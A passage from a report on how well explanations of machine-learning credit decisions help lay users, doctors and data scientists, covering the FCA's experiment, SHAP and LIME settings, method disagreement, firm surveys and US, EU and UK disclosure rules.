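- a prototype, meaning the most similar of a few dozen typical cases that a specially built network had learned
- a combination of all four

Hase and Bansal ran two tests. In the first, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. In the second, students saw one case with its output and predicted the output for an edited version of that case, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the models were right and wrong equally often. A student who simply worked out whether a review was positive would therefore match the model only half the time.

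The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The first two columns of results divide the answers by test, and the last two divide the same answers by type of data. Only the results in bold are statistically significant.

| | New cases | Edited cases | Census records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 69.7% | 63.1% | 70.7% | 62.7% |
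| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | **+11.3** | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +0.9 | +5.7 | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Edits to a counterfactual | −0.9 | +2.5 | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | **+9.5** | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| All four | −2.1 | +7.4 | +0.3 | +3.8 |

The result for LIME on census records is encouraging for lenders, because credit files are also tables. But the experiment was small, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. It also included 20 comparisons, of which about one would be expected to look significant by chance even if none of the explanations helped.

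Averaged over the five kinds of explanation, accuracy rose by 6.1 points for edited versions of the explained case and by 0.2 points for new cases. This difference would be expected if a local explanation mainly describes the model near one case. But memory may account for some of it. Students could look at the explanation while judging an edited case but could not look back at the 16 explained cases while judging new ones, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned.

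An explanation may not apply even to an edited version of the case it explains. The model rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and did not indicate that the output had changed to negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers about this review were right after people saw the explanations.

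### Seeing the whole model

If people learn little about new cases from 16 local explanations, they might learn more from the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions. The simpler formula used two features:

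$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000\times\text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

A longer formula used eight. Either one describes the model's decision function completely.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's outputs. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The same happened in the second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth. Publishing a model's weights may therefore do little to help ordinary readers unless the model has very few weights.

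Knowing the formula did not help people use the model well. People would have been more accurate on typical apartments if they had accepted the model's predictions, but those who saw the two-feature formula deviated from those predictions as much as those who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature model.

Seeing the formula also made one kind of error harder to notice. One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not.

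Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula made people worse at correcting the model's error because its numbers distracted them from the apartment. Their later experiments provide some evidence for this. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the error. In the fourth, 800 participants gave no estimates beforehand, and those who saw the formula again corrected the error less well, unless they also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The fourth experiment is the better evidence, because the researchers assigned the warning at random and kept everything else the same.

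The researchers had used the formula to work out which apartments the model would overprice, so someone who knew how to read a regression and was looking for faults could have used it to find this one. Participants were pricing one apartment after another and had no particular reason to look for faults.

This study tested a global explanation, and Hase and Bansal tested local ones. The two studies used different tasks and different people, so they don't show which type works better for the same model.

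### The FCA's experiment on credit decisions

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. Participants imagined they had applied for a credit card. They read a profile, which they were to treat as true, and a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could then accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know". They knew the lender's algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

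The algorithm was a decision tree that the researchers had trained on real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation:

- The **data list** gave all six items of data available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants and the source of each item. It warned that the algorithm didn't always consider all six.
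- The **feature explanation** gave only the items that the algorithm had used for this applicant, how important each one was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- The **combined explanation** added the averages and sources to the feature explanation.
- The **rule explanation** added the exact rule to the combined explanation.

Everyone judged the same five applications in random order. Most of these details come from the messages, which the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces.

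| Scenario | Applicant | Decision | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No debt collections or late payments, income £40,000 | approved | correct |
| 2 | Four debt collections, one late payment, income £21,117 | refused | correct |
| 3 | No debt collections, but the lender's message lists one; income £40,000 | refused | wrong: false data |
| 4 | One debt collection, no late payments, income £180,000 | refused | wrong: relied too much on one feature |
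| 5 | One late payment, 80% of credit limit in use, income £280,000 | refused | wrong: ignored relevant features |

Participants could check the error in scenario 3 by comparing the message with the profile. In scenarios 4 and 5, the lender had applied its rule correctly, but the rule was faulty. The rule in scenario 4 was to refuse anyone with a debt collection in the past 24 months. To challenge that refusal, participants had to decide for themselves that someone earning £180,000 was probably a good risk.

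The data list served as the control. The table shows how many people in that group answered correctly, followed by the difference in percentage points for each other group.

| | Data list | Feature explanation | Combined | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| 1: correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2: correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
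| 4: relied on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| 5: ignored features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which change would help most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Understood the algorithm's role | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm had reached its decision were consistently less likely to notice that its reasoning was poor, and these differences are too large to be chance. The differences for the two correct decisions are small enough to be chance. The data-list group accepted the correct refusal about as often as the other groups did, so it was not simply more inclined to complain. However, that refusal was easy to judge because the applicant was also using 96% of a £400 credit limit.

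The effect of the rule is the clearest, because the rule was the only difference between the last two groups. It lowered the share of correct answers from 71% to 59% in scenario 4, from 36% to 31% in scenario 5 and from 95% to 93% in scenario 3. The rule was also the most informative explanation by Günther and colleagues' definition. A reader could use the rule in scenario 4 to work out the algorithm's decision for every applicant with a recent debt collection. On this evidence, a reader who is given the rule is less likely to question the decision function, despite knowing more about it.

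### Contesting a refusal and getting a better result

The lender's message warned that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, and participants who challenged a decision picked their reason from a list. According to the FCA's annex, among those who challenged the refusal in scenario 3, which involved false data, 69% of the data-list group and 80% of the feature group gave false data as the reason. Multiplying these figures by the shares who challenged at all shows that about 64% of the data-list group both challenged the refusal and gave the right reason, compared with about 75% of the feature group. For an applicant with a false entry on file, the feature group's 11-point advantage is probably more relevant than the 2-point difference in the main results.

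The same calculation gives the data list a larger advantage in scenario 5. About 31% of the group given the list challenged the refusal because the algorithm had ignored something important, compared with 14% to 16% of the other groups. In scenario 4, fewer than a fifth of successful challengers in any group said that the algorithm relied too much on one feature. Most chose the closely related reason that it had ignored other information, so their answers don't show that they misunderstood the problem.

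Feature explanations did much better on recourse. Participants looked again at the applicant from scenario 2 and picked the change they thought most likely to lead to approval. Only 67% of the data-list group chose the right answer, a below-average number of debt collections, compared with 83% to 86% of the other groups. A lender choosing between these messages would have to decide whether it mainly wanted to help customers improve their chances or help them question its rules.

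People often misunderstood the algorithm's role, although every message described it. The algorithm flagged risky applications for staff to review and did not reject anyone by itself. Fewer than half of the people in each group picked this description, and the rule group did worst, at about 34%. The printed rule ended with an instruction to reject the application, which may have led people to think the algorithm decided alone.

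### Why more explanation made people worse at spotting bad rules

The results surprised the researchers, according to the FCA's summary of *Credit where credit is due*, so they formed their two hypotheses afterwards. One is that simple errors are easier to see when there is less to read. In scenario 3, people with the feature explanation had one row of data to check, while those with the data list had six. This hypothesis fits the apartment experiments. It also implies that the feature explanation could lose its advantage when an algorithm uses many features, because the explanation would then be long too.

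The other hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether that logic is sensible. The extra harm from the rule supports this, because the rule makes it very easy to check what the lender did.

Part of the gap may also come from another difference between the messages. In scenario 4, the data list showed the applicant's income of £180,000 next to an average of £43,166. The other messages left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it. All participants could find the income in the profile, but only the data-list group was shown how far it was above the average. This difference can't explain the additional effect of the rule, since the combined and rule messages contained the same table. Testing a message with both the rule and the unused data would show how much each matters.

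The overall scores depend heavily on which errors the researchers included. Two of the five scenarios involved flawed logic and one involved false data. For a lender whose mistakes came almost entirely from false records, the feature explanation would have been slightly better than the data list.

The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if it didn't match their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. But lenders have other criteria, as Belton and colleagues acknowledge, and a cautious lender might well refuse anyone with a recent debt collection. Participants who accepted the refusal in scenario 4 may have been agreeing with a strict policy.

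The tree was much simpler than many lending models, and it used no more than four features for any of the five applicants. The applicants were invented, whereas real applicants know their own finances and have more reason to object. Every group received an explanation, because the researchers thought people could not usefully judge a decision they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore compares kinds of explanation and can't show whether any of them is better than none.

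### Feeling informed

People who saw the algorithm's logic were more likely to find the information sufficient, even though their judgements were worse on average. They also said they would feel more confident about disagreeing with a decision they already thought was wrong, but people with that confidence can still fail to notice that a decision is wrong.

Hase and Bansal found no clear link between how highly students rated an explanation and how well they then predicted the model's output. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range is consistent with a modest link, but Chen and colleagues found almost no link for language models' explanations of their own answers.

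Such ratings can be wrong because of what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Studies have found this illusion in people's understanding of bicycles, tides and voting. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, investigated whether people without technical training have the same illusion about a model after reading local explanations.

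In a study by Chromik and colleagues, participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and the shading of each cell showed that feature's SHAP value. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven features, whose values can be combined in 384 ways. Forty people took part with a researcher watching, and another 107 took part online. The researchers asked participants how well they thought they understood the model as a whole, tested that understanding, and then asked again. Participants rated their understanding lower the second time.

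Chromik and colleagues suggest that SHAP values encourage the illusion because they reduce a complicated interaction to one number per feature. In Model A, for example, a low earner's default gets a negative SHAP value, so a reader could easily conclude that the default counted against the applicant, although it had no effect on the decision.

The illusion is so common elsewhere that SHAP values may not have caused it. But the explanations didn't prevent it, and a lender that only asks customers whether they understood will probably get answers that are too favourable.

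### Professional knowledge without machine learning knowledge

Most participants in these experiments were neither lenders nor machine learning specialists. Someone who knows the subject well might notice a faulty model without understanding how models work. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

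Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were images. Two cases had no prediction, to measure clinicians' unaided accuracy, according to Physician's Weekly (2023). For the other cases, some predictions came from a standard model and some from a model with a systematic bias.

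According to a summary by the patient safety website pslhub (2023), diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher with the standard model and its explanations than without a model, but 11.3% lower with the biased model, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4% increase includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it does not measure the contribution of the explanations alone.

The clinicians knew the diseases, so they probably didn't fail for lack of medical knowledge. To reject a biased prediction, they also had to recognise from an image that the model was relying on something irrelevant. Training in machine learning might have helped, but it would not have been enough if the images were as ambiguous as the X-ray maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, some of which seemed to highlight a hospital tag that the model ignored. A loan officer reading "recent default" has an easier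 task than a doctor reading a highlighted image, because the officer at least knows which fact the explanation refers to.

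## Studies of the specialists who apply the methods

An analyst has to choose and set up an explanation method before a loan officer can see a reason such as "recent default". The settings affect which reasons appear in the explanation, but the standard software has preset values for most of them, so an analyst can produce an explanation with a few lines of code and never learn that there were choices to make.

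### The choices behind one explanation

With LIME, the analyst sets the width of the neighbourhood, and this choice can make the missing guarantor in Model A look negligible or as important as the default. The analyst also decides how many random variations of the case to generate. If there are too few, two runs on the same refusal can give different explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) raised the number until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and settled on 3,000 variations per case for tables of data. For SHAP values, they could try all 128 combinations of seven features. With 20 features there were too many combinations to try, so they sampled 3,000.

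SHAP also needs a reference population. An analyst can compare the refused applicant with everyone, with a group, or with a single person. These are the SHAP values for Model A's refused applicant, who has a high income, a default and no guarantor, under six different choices:

| Compared with | Income | Default | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| all approved applicants | −0.125 | −0.625 | −0.25 |
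| all high earners | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| one approved applicant: high income, no default, guarantor | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| one approved applicant: low income, no default, guarantor | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| one approved applicant: low income, default, guarantor | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

To check the fifth row, we can start with the approved low earner, who scores 1, and change the three entries to the refused applicant's values one at a time. Adding the default lowers the score to 0 if the income has already changed to high. Removing the guarantor lowers it to 0 if the income has not yet changed. Each drop occurs in three of the six possible orders, so each of these two features gets −0.5. The income change lowers the score in one order and raises it in another, so its average effect is 0.

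A lender that listed every feature with a negative value as a reason for refusal could therefore blame the default alone, the default and the missing guarantor, or the high income and the missing guarantor. All three lists would come from correct calculations on the same model and applicant, but they answer different questions. The third row explains why this high earner did worse than other high earners, and it leaves out the guarantor, who could not have helped. But an analyst would only think of comparing the applicant with other high earners after noticing that Model A applies a different rule to them, which is what the explanation was supposed to help the analyst notice.

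The analyst must also choose how SHAP handles correlated features. Suppose the credit file has a fourth entry, which records whether a debt collector has contacted the applicant. It is "yes" for everyone with a recent default and "no" for everyone else, and Model A ignores it. SHAP averages over unknown features. If the analyst lets these vary independently of the known ones, the debt collector entry gets zero and the other values stay the same. If the analyst averages only over people who match the known entries, the default and the debt collector entry get −0.167 each, the missing guarantor gets −0.125 and income gets −0.042.

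The second option gives joint first place to an entry that the model never uses. The first option avoids this, but it runs the model on imaginary people who have a default and have not heard from a debt collector. Which option is better depends on whether the explanation should describe how the model uses its inputs or how much an observer can learn from each entry about the likely score.

The output scale can also change which feature ranks first. Many credit models calculate log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default, then convert it to a probability. For popular kinds of tree model, the standard SHAP software uses log-odds unless the analyst asks for probabilities. Suppose a model uses only debts and job history, and the reference population has two people. If they had the applicant's debts but kept their own job histories, their risks of default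 would be 50% and 1%, an average of 25.5%. If they had the applicant's job history but kept their own debts, the risks would be 40% and 5%, an average of 22.5%. With only two features, the one with the higher average gets the higher SHAP value, so debts rank first. In log-odds, the averages are −2.3 for debts and −1.7 for job history, so job history ranks first.

For counterfactuals, the analyst decides which changes the search may return and how much each one counts. If every change is allowed and counts equally, the closest counterfactual for Model A's applicant removes the default. If the analyst rules that out because nobody can undo a recent default, the search returns a lower income and a guarantor. It returns the same result if removing a default is allowed but counts three times as much as any other change. If the analyst forbids both removing the default and lowering the income,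 there is no counterfactual, and someone has to decide what to tell the applicant.

### How data scientists use the tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether data scientists could use two popular tools, SHAP and InterpretML, to find common problems in data and models. InterpretML can train additive models and plot the curve for each feature. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the researchers first interviewed six data scientists about the problems they usually encounter. They then watched 11 others use a tool, asked them about it, and surveyed another 197.

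The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study covered both an interpretable model and a post-hoc method, so people may still need training even if a readable model replaces a complex one. Okeson and colleagues later found something similar in developers who relied on average SHAP values until they saw other rankings.

Eleven people are too few to say how common each error is. Someone who misreads a chart in a survey might also have more time at work, know the data better and have colleagues who would spot the mistake. Over-trust is still worrying in this group, because lenders rely on data scientists to notice when an explanation is wrong.

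A smaller study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), had a better result. It describes interviews with ten machine learning practitioners who carried out a practical task with a new tool. The tool measured each feature's weight of evidence, meaning how strongly the feature favours one outcome over another. Most of the ten used the tool successfully to answer questions about the model, although they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities, meaning how likely each outcome is before looking at a case's details.

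That gap in knowledge could matter a great deal in lending. Suppose 5% of borrowers default, and defaulters are four times as likely as other borrowers to have a file like this applicant's. The applicant's risk of default is then about 17%, but a reader who forgot how rare defaults are might put it at 80%. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* argues that every interpretability tool should come with a well-designed tutorial, even for experienced practitioners.

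People with technical training also seem to react to explanations differently from people without it. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports that in a case study, familiarity with computing affected how confident people were in explanations and how understandable they found them. The finding came from qualitative comments, and the paper uses it to argue for further studies that give engineers and laypeople the same explanation. Differences in confidence don't show which group understood the explanations better, and Kaur and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the trained group did.

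### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used local explanations in their daily work and explained models to customers and managers. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. People who run only one method are probably less familiar with these disagreements.

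The interviewees saw a disagreement if two explanations had different top features (21 people), gave the top features opposite signs (19), put them in a different order (18), or ranked two features of particular interest differently (16). One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees did not mind that the numbers themselves differed. All but one thought that numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

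The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

The others add stricter conditions or compare whole rankings. The last column below shows the results for LIME and approximate SHAP values (KernelSHAP) on a network that recognises objects in photographs.

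| Measure | What it compares | LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | shared top features | 0.95 |
| Sign agreement | shared top features with the same sign | 0.92 |
| Rank agreement | shared top features in the same position | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared top features with the same position and sign | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | two rankings of chosen features, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical) | 0.90 |
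| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of chosen features that appear in the same order | 0.93 |

These were among the best results in the study. The researchers tested six methods on photographs, news articles, COMPAS data and German loan applications. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, and the other four were based on the model's slopes: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the slopes over slightly altered copies of the case), gradient times input (which multiplies each slope by the feature's value) and integrated gradients.

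On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders, with a rank correlation below zero. The methods disagreed more about the German loan applications, which have 20 features. For news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when the researchers compared individual pixels.

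Feature agreement makes some of these explanations look more alike than they are. For the COMPAS data, the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and it would average 0.71 for two random rankings. The measures that consider order or sign are more informative here.

Two explanation methods can give conflicting results without either being wrong. Suppose a model scores applicants with a weighted sum of independent features, and income has a positive weight. For an applicant with below-average income, the gradient for income is positive, because earning more would raise the score, but the SHAP value is negative, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average.

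Differences of this kind probably explain one of the clearest patterns in the results. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair gives slopes, while the second gives contributions, which also depend on the applicant's own values. Han and colleagues found a similar split when they compared methods on models whose weights they knew.

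Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is useful, either. For Model A's refused applicant, LIME with halving weights and SHAP with the whole population agree perfectly on all six measures. Both rank the default first and the missing guarantor second, with negative signs, and both assign zero to income. An analyst who compared them as a check would be reassured that the guarantor mattered.

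*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers adjust how much explanation methods disagree when they train the model. This could spare analysts some confusion, and a model on which several methods agree may well be simpler. But the paper takes no position on whether the explanations are true, and LIME and SHAP already agree on Model A.

Krishna and colleagues tested only one configuration of each method, so their results don't cover disagreements between analysts who use the same method with different settings. The table of reference populations shows such disagreements. If one analyst compared the refused applicant with the approved high earner and another with the approved low earner who has a default, their lists of top features would not overlap.

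On the two tables of data, the researchers also trained logistic regressions, which calculate log-odds as a weighted sum of the features. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural networks as for the regressions. The regression was as accurate as the network on the COMPAS data (84%) and slightly more accurate on the loan applications (74% against 70%), though the gap on the loan data is only about eight of 200 applicants and could be chance. A lender with this data would have lost no measurable accuracy by choosing the regression, and its analysts could have read the weights directly. Rudin cites results like this in favour of interpretable models.

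### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people what they would do about a disagreement. Twelve worked in industry as data scientists or engineers, and 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, each labeled with its method, for outputs from the network trained on COMPAS data. The participants knew which seven features the network used and could follow links to the papers describing the methods. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

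When participants saw at least some disagreement, they could pick one of the two explanations or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP most often, in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in only 7%.

About a third of participants' reasons concerned the method in general, such as its theory, its stability or how recently its paper had appeared. In another 23%, participants said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. These reasons have some value, because some methods have better foundations than others. But they would apply equally to any defendant and any model, so they don't show which explanation describes this output correctly. SHAP's theory also doesn't specify which reference population to use, and that choice can completely change the answer.

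In the last large group of reasons, 32%, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better. For example, some expected the number of previous crimes to matter and preferred the explanation that gave it more weight. An analyst's intuition is useful for judging whether a model is sensible, but it is a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate, because a faulty model may rely on things that make no sense. If a network relied on race, an analyst who trusted the more intuitive explanation could reject the one that revealed this.

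Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to the issue. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method that was easiest to implement or had the best documentation. Five had no way of resolving disagreements, and two used a measure of how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

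Krishna and colleagues summarise this by saying that 86% of responses involved arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution. That figure represents 12 people, so a few different answers would have changed it considerably. The responses are good evidence that some trained people have no sound way of choosing, but they are too few to estimate the proportion reliably.

The two who measured faithfulness had the most defensible approach, but it still requires judgement because, as Han and colleagues showed, the result can depend on how the tester changes the inputs. An analyst first has to decide what the explanation is for. If a customer only wants to know whether a guarantor would have helped, rerunning the model with a guarantor added answers the question without any attribution method.

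### Firms that don't fully understand their models

A lender could make up for one analyst's gaps by employing others who know more. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms about their AI for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 118 responded, 50 of them UK banks. Of the firms using AI or planning to use it within three years, 46% reported that, as organisations, they had only a "partial understanding" of their AI technologies, and 34% reported a "complete understanding".

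Among the firms using AI, 81% used at least one explanation method, and 64% used SHAP values. More than half used three or more methods, so their analysts have probably encountered the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues describe. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, was the most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses. Firms ranked a shortage of talent and skills second among the non-regulatory constraints on AI.

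Firms can evidently own the software and still understand the model only partly. However, the firms rated their own understanding, and Chromik and colleagues' experiment suggests that people often overestimate theirs until someone tests it. The question also covered all of a firm's AI, most of which has nothing to do with lending decisions.

The firms' incomplete understanding was largely due to models from other companies, which made up a third of reported uses. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told MPs that managers' understanding of models was a concern, perhaps especially when the models come from third parties.

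The regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of them completed the full survey, and 86% of respondents used AI. The survey now reports understanding of bought and in-house models separately. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% had it of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the vendor.

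Third-party systems also made up 53% of the systems that firms rated as having a high impact on their business, compared with 35% in 2024. The regulators warned against comparing the surveys directly because the respondents and the scope had changed, but those changes cannot explain the gap between 77% and 24%, which comes from a single survey. DIGIT reports that generative AI, such as systems that write text, made up 56% of all the systems in the new survey, so the figures don't show how well lenders understand their credit models in particular.

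A lender that buys a credit model may have trouble explaining it. If the vendor lets the lender submit altered cases, the lender's analysts can run LIME or SHAP, but they may not know which population the vendor trained the model on. Some explanations are also informative only given a limit on the model's complexity, which the analysts may not have. If the vendor supplies only a score and a list of reasons, the lender knows little more about the model than the applicant does, and cannot check whether another reference population would have produced a different list. According to Wraight, 54% of respondents had difficulty applying their usual model risk controls to vendors' models, making this one of the most common governance problems.

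### Whether software can supply the expertise

One reply is that software can do the analyst's job. TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna, Lakkaraju and Singh presented in 2023, lets people ask questions about a machine learning model in ordinary language. More recent systems go further in turning technical output into prose. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studied written explanations of the charts that explanation methods produce. Language models that can read images wrote these explanations, and the study examined how they affected people's perceived understanding of the charts and perceived trust in them.

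Perceived understanding is reasonable to measure if the aim is to make charts less intimidating, but the experiments by the FCA and by Chromik and colleagues are reasons not to treat it as real understanding.

Even readers who understood every word could be misled if the analyst had chosen the wrong settings. A language model given SHAP values of −0.5 for the default and −0.5 for the missing guarantor might write, "Your application was refused because of your recent default and because you have no guarantor." Given the values from the comparison with an approved low earner who has a default, it might write that the applicant was refused because of a high income and the lack of a guarantor. Both sentences would translate the numbers accurately, but a reader could not tell from the numbers or the sentences that a guarantor could not have changed the decision.

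An assistant that can also run calculations could catch this by adding a guarantor to the refused applicant's file, submitting the file to Model A and checking that the score remains 0. Software can already plan such experiments, as Karvonen and colleagues' AI agent did with prompts for language models. A credit model with a few dozen features is in some ways easier to test, because it returns the same score for the same file every time and each run takes very little computation.

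The assistant would still have to run the right experiment. If it tried many settings and reported the most common reasons, it would fail for Model A, even though this approach sounds cautious. The missing guarantor has a negative value in four of the six reference populations in the table, so by majority vote the assistant would list it as a reason for refusal.

But rerunning the model with a guarantor shows only whether having one would change the decision. A validator may want to know whether the model treats high and low earners differently, and a customer may want to know why other people with the same income got a loan. The choice of method depends on who is asking, what changes are realistic and how the features are related in the data. A capable assistant could ask about all of this, and a lender could include much of it in the assistant's instructions, but then someone at the lender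 needs to know what to write.

Researchers could test an assistant's choices as they test explanation methods, by giving it models with known decision functions. In a simple first test using Model A, they could check whether the assistant tells the refused applicant to find a guarantor and whether it notices that income decides which rule applies. A harder test would include correlated features and ask for explanations for different readers, so that no single setting was right throughout. Researchers would score the assistant on whether its statements about the model were true, not on users' opinions of the explanations.

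An assistant that passed the test could save lenders much specialist work. Someone would still have to notice when it met a case unlike those in the test, and Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists trusted their tools too readily. The assistant would also need access to the model and suitable data. If the lender bought its credit model, it may have to negotiate that access with the vendor before a person or a program can check the reasons the lender gives customers.

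## What the law says consumers must be told

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its main reasons, whatever model it used. EU law also entitles many applicants to learn something about the model's general logic, though they usually have to ask. The table covers the main laws in force in December 2026 and two whose dates need explaining.

| Law | Where | Reasons for one decision | General logic |
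|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | US | yes, the principal reasons | no |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | US | only for the credit score | no |
| Senate Bill 26-189 | Colorado, from January 2027 | the system's role in the decision | no |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | EU | yes, as part of explaining the logic | yes, as applied to the person |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | EU | yes, on request | yes, on request |
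| AI Act, Article 86 | EU, date uncertain for credit | the main elements of the decision | no |
| UK GDPR | UK | information about the decision | yes |
| Consumer Duty | UK | not explicitly | not explicitly |

### Principal reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 1976, Congress added a duty to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

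Under Regulation B, a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't score highly enough. The official commentary on these notices, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is more precise about what counts as a reason:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant may not see, such as the age of a car.
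- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.

Because of the last rule, a lawful notice may contain only the name of a feature, which is much less information than a SHAP value or a counterfactual provides. Model A's applicant could receive the words "recent default", which are clear enough, but someone who read "number of credit accounts" would have to guess whether they had too many or too few. Neither applicant would learn anything from the notice about how the model treats other people.

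The commentary also covers lenders that combine a model with human judgement. If the applicant passes the model's scoring but an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and an employee refuses the loan after a review, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

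### Choosing among the reasons

For refusals based on a credit score, the CFPB commentary accepts two ways of selecting the reasons. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average is taken over either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

The choice can change the reasons. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 100.

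| | Income | Credit history | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 35 | 45 | 22 | 102 |
| Average of all applicants | 60 | 48 | 25 | 133 |

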